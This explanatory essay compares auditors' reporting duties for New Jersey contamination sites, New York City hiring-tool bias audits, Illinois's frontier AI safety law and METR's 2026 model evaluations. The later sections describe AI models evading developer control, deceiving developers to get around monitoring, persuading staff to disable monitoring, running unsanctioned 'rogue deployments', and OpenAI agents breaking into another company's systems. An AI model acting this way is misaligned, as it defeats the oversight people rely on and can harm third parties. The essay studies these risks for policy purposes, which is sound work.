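*Immediate Environmental Concerns*, an article by two practitioners in New Jersey Business Magazine, counts 513 active cases of immediate concern in the state and about 287 closed ones. It quotes the definition used before 2019, so the figures are probably at least seven years old. About 95% of the active cases involved contaminated indoor air. Licensed professionals were handling 216 of the active cases, and public money was paying for the other 297, mostly because nobody knew where the contamination came from.

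These numbers show that the state receives calls about many urgent hazards and follows them up, since the department assigns a case manager to each. But the numbers don't measure how many calls came from professionals whose clients would have preferred they stay quiet, or how many hazards nobody reported.

One disciplinary case shows how narrowly the board has read the duty. After a metal-plating company closed, the owner's widow hired a professional to investigate and clean up the site. The professional found solvents in the groundwater and called the hotline. Then the widow died, and nobody authorised further work. In early 2014 a state inspector found the building unsecured, with containers of possibly hazardous material inside and out. That May another official visited with the professional and had to direct him to call the hotline about the conditions. The state filed a complaint alleging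 that he had failed to report leaking chemicals.

The professional replied that his client had not hired him to clear out the building or dispose of waste. In *SRPL Board Complaint No. 003A-2015*, the board found no violation. It decided that neglect by the people responsible for the site could not "create an obligation" for him. That is a good reason for not requiring him to remove the containers, but a weaker one for excusing him for failing to call. On the duty to report, the board relied on the lack of evidence that anything had escaped or that an immediate concern existed. Even the official who had told him to call said she had not identified a discharge.

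The definition in force at the time covered "any other condition" that posed an immediate threat, and abandoned chemicals in an open building might well have met it. The federal government thought the site bad enough to finish removing the hazards. The board did not explain why these conditions fell short. The 2019 wording would make a similar complaint harder to win, because chemicals still in their containers are not confirmed contamination, and a professional may now not have to report them until they leak.

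The board also limits the duty to professional work. In its *003B-2015 Complaint*, it accepted that a licensed professional had failed to report a hazardous discharge, but found no violation because he was the polluter and was not acting as a site professional.

The wider record shows that the board is willing to discipline people. Its *Case Summaries of Board Disciplinary Decisions* lists about 140 complaints since 2011, and the board found a violation in more than 80 of them. The list does not count how many involved a failure to report an urgent danger, so it can't show whether professionals obey that part of the law. The board's *List of Inactive LSRPs, Expired and Suspended Licenses* shows no suspended licences as of August 2026.

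In February 2026, a professional in Massachusetts agreed to an 18-month suspension without admitting any violation. The Massachusetts LSP Board reports that the state had accused the professional of making false statements and of failing to recognise an imminent hazard in a home. New Jersey's reporting duty would not cover a failure to recognise a hazard, because it applies only once a professional has specific knowledge of one. New Jersey's board would have to rely on the Act's general requirement of reasonable care, which depends on what other professionals would have noticed.

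## New York City's hiring-tool audits: a test limited to race and sex

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. The required test covers only race and sex. The people who audit hiring software under the law have no duty like that of the professionals who oversee clean-ups in New Jersey, who must phone the state about certain dangers even if no client asked about them.

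### Which tools, which auditors and what employers publish

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Such a tool uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank or classify candidates for a job or promotion. The law excludes spam filters and spreadsheets.

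The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and wrote the detailed rule. The rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. For example, the law applies if an employer gives a CV-scoring tool 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each. If the employer cuts the tool to 30% and raises one interview to 40%, the law no longer applies, even though the tool scores everyone as before.

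An auditor must be able to judge impartially, must never have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The rule requires no licence or qualification.

The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary gives the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the selection rates and impact ratios, and the number of people the auditor left out because their race or sex was unknown. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

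### The impact ratio

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool advances 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%). The ratio for women is 47.0 divided by 48.0, or 0.98. The same tool advances 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.84. The auditor repeats the calculation for each combination of race and sex, such as Asian women.

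Some tools produce a score and leave the employer to decide who advances. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In another of the city's examples, a tool that scores "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, though the employer might well be violating other laws.

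### What the required test leaves out

The test omits age, disability and religion, all of which American employment law protects. It uses the race and sex categories that employers already report to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. That makes the data easier to get, but it is no reason to think other groups are at less risk of discrimination.

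The test also does not check whether the tool can tell good candidates from bad ones. A tool that gave out random scores would treat large groups almost equally and get ratios close to 1. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interviewer entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for competence in English.

Even for race and sex, comparing the share of each group that scores above the median can miss a disparity. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, women advance at a quarter of the men's rate.

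Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give that group's numbers and the auditor's reason. In practice this mostly affects Indigenous applicants.

### An auditor who notices the older applicants

Suppose an auditor receives records for 1,000 applicants. The records happen to include graduation years, and the auditor sees that few older applicants have advanced.

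| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 220 | 44% | 1.00 |
| Women | 500 | 220 | 44% | 1.00 |
| Under 50 | 800 | 400 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 50 and over | 200 | 40 | 20% | 0.40 |

If the figures for race are equally even, the required tables will show no problem. Neither the law nor the rule requires the auditor to tell anyone about the last row. Both impose duties on employers and employment agencies. The fines apply to "any person" who breaks the law, but no clause covers what an auditor should do with a finding.

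The auditor is still free to include a page on age. The law defines a bias audit as one that "shall include but not be limited to" the race and sex test, and the rule describes its calculations as a minimum. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules leave the auditor to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. So an auditor who adds the page is still doing the audit the law describes, unlike a certifier who records a nonconformity against a requirement that doesn't exist. But the employer only has to publish a summary with the race and sex figures, and can leave out the page on age.

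If an auditor sees signs of age discrimination, the obvious step is to tell the employer in writing. Age discrimination is illegal even though the audit doesn't cover it, and Local Law 144 expressly preserves candidates' right to sue. Consumer Reports mentions a tutoring company that settled with the EEOC over claims that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. A sensible employer would want to know about such a problem, but its lawyers might prefer a phone call, because a written finding could help a rejected applicant win a lawsuit.

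If the employer ignores the warning, the auditor has few good options. Neither the law nor the rule protects an auditor who breaches confidentiality to tell the EEOC. Refusing to sign would put less pressure on the employer than it would have at Brumadinho, because the race and sex audit has no pass mark and is complete without the age figures, and the employer could hire another auditor.

A rejected applicant would probably struggle to sue the auditor, because a lost job offer is closer to the financial losses in the accountants' cases than to the physical harm in the cantaloupe cases. The auditor would face more legal risk if the report called the tool "free from bias" when the auditor knew about the older applicants, because that statement would be a half-truth like the footnote in the Continental Vending case.

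### Early evidence from auditors and employers

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024 for *Auditing Work* (2024). They found little agreement about what an auditor's job is. Some interviewees only ran the test and wrote the report, while others also advised clients on reducing bias. Some prepared companies for audits, and a few certified that someone else had done an audit properly. Two thought that independence ruled out giving advice, so they did not call themselves auditors.

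One of those two said that candidates and companies have very different needs and did not think the firm had to satisfy both. This describes the older applicants' position, since the auditor may sympathise with them but works for the employer.

Interviewees also had trouble getting data because vendors often held it and resisted sharing it, and non-disclosure agreements made access harder. One client had no records of gender and assumed a 50/50 split because the national population is split roughly that way. One interviewee said it would be easy to pick rows of data that gave "stellar results". If auditors struggle to get reliable figures for sex, they will seldom have them for age or disability. The study can't show how common these problems were, since the researchers sent 42 invitations and some auditors with published reports declined.

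*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) looked at the law from a job seeker's perspective. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted audits.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, or may have posted its report where it is hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell a missing audit from an unnecessary one. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about,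 for example, warehouse jobs.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few because auditors had told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market fall short of that figure. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Publishing a low ratio can give the EEOC or a claimant evidence against the employer, while withholding it risks a modest city fine. An employer that withholds a result the law requires it to publish is unlikely to volunteer one about age, which the audit doesn't have to cover.

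The tools did worse in a larger collection of audits. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 they could find up to early November 2024, and 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts with the earlier figure less than it seems to, because each audit reports many ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants.

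Nearly every audit covered only the groups the law required. For more than a year, auditors had been free to test for age bias as well, but almost none published such a test. Some auditors do go beyond the required calculation. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practising auditors, treats that calculation as a minimum and argues that mathematical measures alone can't capture the effects of bias.

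### The Comptroller's audit and developments in 2026

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that found the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit.

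The department agreed to most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI conducts many of these audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but its account of the city's promise matches the others. Better enforcement should produce more audits, but they will still omit age unless the city also changes the test.

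Since 1 January 2026, by contrast, Illinois's human rights law has prohibited employers from using AI to discriminate in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). A good result on one prescribed test doesn't prove that an employer has complied with such a ban, but the ban also doesn't require an independent person to examine the data. As recently as November 2026, *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) described discovering new harms as a neglected part of auditing.

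### A narrow test and a clean-looking result

A narrow test has advantages. If every auditor calculates the same ratio for the same groups, a job seeker or regulator can compare employers, and an employer can't shop for an auditor with an easier test. A narrow test is also cheap. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software their auditing firm built to automate compliance. A broader law would need agreed measures for disability and job performance, and a city that had waited for them might still have no audits, since even settling the definitions and outputs of a bias audit is "a herculean task", according to IAPP's *Practical considerations for bias audits under NYC Local Law 144*.

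In practice, the results have been less comparable than the formula suggests. Gerchick and colleagues found that 54% of audits reported a ratio above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Some auditors used invented test data, in one case scores from a random-number function. Employers may also pool their data, so an audit on one company's website may reveal little about how that company uses the tool. Ratios for small groups are also noisy. In the city's example, the tool advances 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and advancing one more would raise the ratio to 0.90.

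Evidence also supports the complaint that readers take a good ratio to mean a tool has no problems. When the law took effect, journalists reported that companies would have to prove their software wasn't sexist or racist. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor announced that tools had "passed" even when race or sex data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

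Most of this harm comes from what people claim about the test, so the city could reduce it without broadening the test much. It could require each summary to state, next to the ratios, that the auditor did not assess age, disability or whether the tool predicts job performance. This statement would be easy to add, but it wouldn't help the older applicants if the auditor had already seen the 0.40. To help them, the city would also have to require auditors to report signs of discrimination against other protected groups, and employers to publish those findings. Auditors could still avoid this duty by asking for files without ages or graduation years, so the city would have to decide whether to make them ask for that information.

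## Illinois's frontier AI law: an audit against the developer's own framework

Illinois leaves the companies under audit to write much of the test themselves, whereas New York City wrote the one its hiring-tool auditors apply. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their own plans for preventing catastrophes and to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow those plans. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), Illinois is the first American state to require third-party audits of AI models.

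The enacted text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a plan and to commission an audit both start on 1 January 2028. Law firms' summaries of the Act differ in places. Cooley (2026), for example, gives 1 January 2028 as the date the Act takes effect.

### The developer writes the framework

The Act applies to anyone who trains a "frontier model", a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Only "large" frontier developers need an audit, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

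A large developer must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that describes how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must address ten subjects, including the thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using models inside the company. The Act doesn't set the thresholds. Illinois took the ten subjects almost word for word from California's 2025 law, SB 53. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks.

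At Brumadinho, the rules probably let the engineer choose the dam's safety margin, but in Illinois the company that wants to release a model chooses the margin. The auditor then checks whether the company kept to it. The law firm Akerman also describes the audit as a check on whether developers follow their stated protocols.

Developers have a reason to promise little, because they can be fined for failing to comply with their own frameworks. A developer that tests a model every two months breaks the law if it committed to monthly tests, while one that tests once a year doesn't if that is all it committed to. However, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can't lower a threshold without disclosing the change.

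### Hiring the auditor and getting access

The auditor needs no licence, but the Act requires "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor and cannot make the payment depend on the result, but it can pick a different auditor the following year. Gujarat's pollution auditors were under much the same pressure when they reported so many false readings.

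Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Before the Act passed, NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, objected that there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing the safety of frontier models. Its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) calls the resulting burden impossible. That goes too far, because general assurance standards such as ISAE 3000 already cover how to gather evidence and word a conclusion. But they don't specify how dangerous a model must be before a careful company would withhold it.

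The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The Act refers to materials and does not expressly mention the model, so an auditor might read the developer's test results without ever running a test. To protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, the developer may also require the auditor to read documents on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and impose confidentiality terms. These precautions are reasonable for files that might help someone build a weapon, but an auditor who leaves without notes will struggle to prove later what the files contained.

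### The report and its redacted copies

The audit covers compliance with section 10 of the Act. That section contains the rules on frameworks, the reports developers publish when they release a model, the summaries of internal risks they send to the state, and a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Cooley describes the audit as covering the whole Act, but the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. The auditor's report must include:

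- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and any recommendations for improving compliance;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has designated and empowered senior people to carry out its duties;
- the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed;
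- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The auditor delivers the report to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the state attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which the Act calls the Agency.

The developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Removing details of a dangerous capability from the public copy makes sense on public safety grounds. But the state's copy omits the same details, so the officials best placed to respond to the danger may not learn what it is.

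Officials can ask for access to the report, but the same redactions apply. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. The developer must keep that version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The Act also exempts from public-records requests any unredacted reports and auditors' working papers that the state obtains, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain them sometimes, perhaps through an investigation or a lawsuit.

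### Three kinds of conduct and a minimum amount of harm

The framework and most of the audit depend on the Act's definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage to property or loss of property. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

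- it provides expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form, and from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm that a model caused in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

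A risk has to meet every part of the definition. The definition covers the risk that a model gives expert help to a terrorist working on a nerve agent that could kill 60 people. It does not cover the risk that a model's bad medical advice kills 500 patients over a year, because bad advice is not on the list and the deaths would not come from a single incident. It also does not cover the risk that a model steals $900 million on its own.

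With a closed list, the developer knows what to test for and the auditor knows what to check. But, as with PFAS, the audit doesn't cover a new danger until someone adds it to the list.

### An auditor finds an exceptionally persuasive model

Suppose an auditor is reading a developer's test results in 2028. One internal experiment shows that the developer's new model changes far more minds in conversation than experienced campaigners do, but the developer's framework doesn't mention persuasion.

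Models had this ability by 2026. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions, who had prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters. Among people who had initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

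The last experiment used real money. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over a control group, while an AI model increased it by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change people's minds permanently on a mass scale, but a fraudster only needs a victim to stay convinced until the money is gone. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt their partner had lied was almost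 unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

An auditor who recognised all this would still have trouble fitting persuasion into the definition.

| Part of the definition | A highly persuasive model |
|---|---|
| Foreseeable and material risk | Foreseeable, because researchers have measured the ability; whether the risk is material depends on the use |
| More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property losses | Unlikely from changing votes or opinions; possible through large-scale fraud |
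| A single incident | Doubtful, because persuasion happens in many separate conversations |
| One of the three kinds of conduct | Persuasion is not listed, but theft by deception and evading control are |
| More than publicly accessible information | Arguable, because the facts may be public even if the speed and volume are new |

If a political campaign used the model to win an election, the harm could be serious, but it would involve no deaths and no lost property.

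Fraud comes closer. If a criminal gang directed the model, the thefts would probably fall outside the second category, which requires conduct without meaningful human oversight. If the model ran the fraud by itself, it would be doing what counts as theft by false pretence when a human does it, but the losses would still have to be large enough. If 200,000 people lost $4,000 each, the losses would total $800 million, which is too little. With 300,000 victims they would total $1.2 billion, but the developer could argue that these were 300,000 incidents instead of one, and the Act doesn't define "incident".

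A persuasive model might also talk the developer's staff into switching off its monitoring. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems with the wrong objectives could influence the people who audit them. Such influence would arguably be evading control, but the auditor would still have to show how it could plausibly lead to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses.

The exclusion for public information is the weakest reason to ignore the finding. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human writing speeds and message lengths, the systems lost their advantage over coached debaters. So the danger seems to come from how much the model can write and how fast, which someone would not gain by finding every fact on a website.

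Persuasiveness is therefore not a catastrophic risk in itself, though some uses of it might be. If the auditor can describe such a use, the developer has to treat it like any other catastrophic risk, and ignoring it might breach the framework. Otherwise, the developer may be in full compliance however persuasive the model is.

### What the auditor may do with the finding

The Act does not require the auditor to look for unlisted dangers or report them to anyone. The best argument for such a duty relies on the requirement to follow best practices. Certifiers have a duty to tell clients about immediate and significant risks. If a court treated that duty as best practice for AI audits too, an auditor would have to report an urgent danger, but only to the developer, whose own staff ran the experiment. The certifiers' duty also belongs to a different kind of audit.

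The auditor is free to raise the finding with the developer's senior managers, who may not have seen it. A useful warning would include more than the test result. For example, it could describe how someone could use the model for fraud and mention that, in published experiments, limits on speed and message length removed the advantage.

The auditor may also put the finding in the report, because the Act lists what the report must include and does not forbid anything else. This could be more effective than adding a page on age to a hiring-tool audit in New York City, which the employer can leave out of its published summary. An Illinois developer has to publish a copy of the report itself, and it can't redact a paragraph just because the paragraph is embarrassing or goes beyond section 10. The auditor could write:

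> In internal tests, this model was far more persuasive than experienced campaigners. The framework does not cover persuasion, and we did not assess the consequences.

Two sentences like these would be little help to a criminal, so the developer would struggle to justify removing them on grounds of public safety. It might instead claim that its test results are trade secrets. The attorney general could challenge an unjustified redaction but would first have to suspect one. The developer could also try to keep such sentences out of the report with a contract that confines it to the required contents. The Act permits confidentiality terms only for certain purposes and doesn't clearly permit or forbid such a contract.

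Going to the state is harder. The Agency must set up a channel through which developers and members of the public can report a "critical safety incident", and nothing in the Act prevents an auditor from using it as a member of the public. But the term covers only four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
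- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A report must give the date of the incident and explain why it qualifies, but a persuasive model that has not yet hurt anyone has caused no incident that a report could put a date on. The state must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

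The channel also doesn't release auditors from their confidentiality terms. An Illinois AI auditor who wants authority to notify officials, similar to what accredited food auditors have, must negotiate for it with the developer.

### Who counts as a covered employee

The Act's whistleblower section forbids a frontier developer from using a contract or retaliation to silence a "covered employee". The employee may tell the Agency, the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

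The law defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents", but doesn't specify whose employee. An audit firm's employee who examines those risks could argue that the definition covers them, but the rest of the section makes this unlikely. The developer has to display notices in its workplaces or write to each covered employee every year, and its officers and directors receive the complaints. These duties fit the developer's own staff. The definition doesn't cover the audit firm itself, which is not an employee. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the California law as protecting "employees or contractors", but California's nearly identical definition mentions only employees.

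Another part of the Act gives an audit firm's staff some protection by adding a clause to Illinois's general Whistleblower Act. The clause bars employers from retaliating against an employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the AI law. Unlike several older clauses, it is not limited to the employer's own activities, so an audit firm with employees in Illinois apparently could not dismiss one of them for telling the attorney general that a client had broken the AI law. The clause does not stop the client from suing for breach of confidence, and it does not protect an employee who reports a danger that involves no violation.

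A self-employed auditor probably has less protection. The Illinois General Assembly's definitions exclude a worker who is free from the employer's control, works outside its usual business or premises, and has an independently established trade or profession. Mondaq's *Illinois Broadens Scope of Whistleblower Act* interprets this as excluding independent contractors. An auditor who is independent enough to satisfy the AI law will usually meet all three conditions.

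The developer's staff have stronger protection than the auditor. One of the older clauses protects an employee who tells a government agency about an employer's practice that they believe, in good faith, poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger need not involve 50 casualties or any of the three listed kinds of conduct. An engineer who ran the persuasion experiment might therefore be protected when reporting a planned release, if the danger was specific enough, but the auditor who read the results would not be.

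### Who pays the penalties

Only large frontier developers face the Act's main fines, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to commission an audit, publish a required document, report an incident or follow the developer's own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these fines, and the Act gives injured people no new right to sue.

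An auditor who signs a careless report faces no fine under the Act, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk doesn't apply to auditors. The Act preserves duties and remedies under other laws, so a client or an injured person could still try to sue for negligence. But the auditor agreed to check compliance with section 10, and could argue, as Bureau Veritas did about Rana Plaza, that it never agreed to examine anything else. Fraud victims would have an even harder case, because they would be suing over lost money rather than physical injury.

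The Act has no equivalent of the protection from lawsuits that Section 10A gives accountants who report to the SEC. An auditor who tells the state about persuasion without permission may therefore face a claim for breach of contract, while staying silent carries little legal risk. Developers have a reason to enforce that silence, because Cooley warns them that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, and a warning about an unlisted danger would help a claimant later harmed by that danger.

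### California and New York

Illinois copied its definition of catastrophic risk from California, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same one. A persuasive model would be no easier to fit into California's or New York's law than into Illinois's, and neither of those two laws requires an audit.

Secondary sources conflict on whether New York requires an independent audit, because the law changed after the governor signed it. The version signed on 19 December 2025 required one every year. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* described that duty but said it was unclear whether agreed amendments would keep it. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. They replaced the entire original text, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms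 that they dropped the audit. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) contains no audit duty and no whistleblower section.

The California column below follows the copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | Illinois | California | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2027 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2028 | None | None |
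| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | Yes | No |
| Highest main fine per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Regular official recommendations | Any change to the Act, from 2029 | Which models and developers the law covers, from 2027 | Any change to the Act, from 2028 |

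The last row matters most for unlisted dangers. California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but its instructions don't include the definition of "catastrophic risk". Officials in Illinois and New York may recommend any change, so they could propose adding persuasion. The New York office may also consider new reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature.

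New York's text expressly allows a developer to argue that another person or organisation caused a disaster. An outside evaluator who had noticed a danger and said nothing would be an obvious one to blame.

Illinois will let developers comply by following a federal law that requires equivalent audits, but as of July 2026 federal legislators had published only a discussion draft.

### The EU Code of Practice

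The European Union treats persuasion differently. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter applies to the most capable models and lists four risks that signatories must always assess. Three resemble those on the American list: weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which includes using persuasion to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Under the code, the developer in the example would have had to assess its model's persuasiveness even if nobody had yet lost money.

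The Code also requires signatories to list other risks, beyond those four, that the model could pose to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and to decide which are serious and widespread enough to count as systemic. They must include open-ended tests that could reveal unexpected behaviour. The duty to look for these risks falls on the developer, which knows the model best and can pay for the work. But the developer still decides which risks are systemic, so it could dismiss one too easily.

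Qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model too. A developer can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. These evaluators examine the model itself, so they are more likely to notice a harm that nobody listed than an Illinois auditor, who mainly compares a company's conduct with its promises. The developer must give the EU's AI Office any available reports from them, subject to confidentiality. The evaluators don't sign the Code and have no duty under it to warn anyone, so what they can report directly depends largely on their agreements with the developer.

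## METR's 2026 reviews: what voluntary evaluators reported and left out

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests the most capable AI models under agreements with their developers. No law requires developers to give METR access. In 2026 METR published a report on four companies, several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and an investigation of OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems. It also published the main terms of each arrangement, so readers can work out what would probably happen if METR found a danger outside the question it had agreed to examine.

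### Access in place of a fee

According to its website, METR is funded by donations. Its policy is not to take payment from a company for assessing it, though it accepts free use of the companies' models. METR therefore avoids one pressure on the auditors in the Gujarat experiment, who were paid by the plants they audited. But a company can still decide not to invite METR back, and METR can't get that company's unreleased models and internal records from anyone else.

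METR also limits what its own staff can tell one another, using six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know what an unreleased model can do or which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes leaks less likely, but a researcher who notices something strange outside their own field can't simply ask a colleague who knows the subject.

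### Four companies and a silent exit

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies had approved the non-public facts it could disclose.

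The report assessed one danger, a "rogue deployment", in which a group of AI agents runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it very hard to shut down. Because the report focused on agents inside the companies, it left out most of what customers or criminals might do with a released model. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can't use the report to tell which had the weakest safeguards.

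The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements, which had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor corrections and additions in response. According to The Decoder, the report documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies.

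But any company could leave without METR announcing it, until it approved the release of non-public information. A fifth company could have joined, read an alarming private report and withdrawn without the public knowing, though there is no evidence that this happened. Job seekers in New York City face the same difficulty when an employer has published no audit. Companies are most likely to leave when the findings are bad, so the report is weakened most as a guide to companies that aren't in it.

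METR was frank about the other compromises. It wrote that its need for strong working relationships with companies affected how hard it resisted redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering points that it could not firmly defend and that had little to do with its main question.

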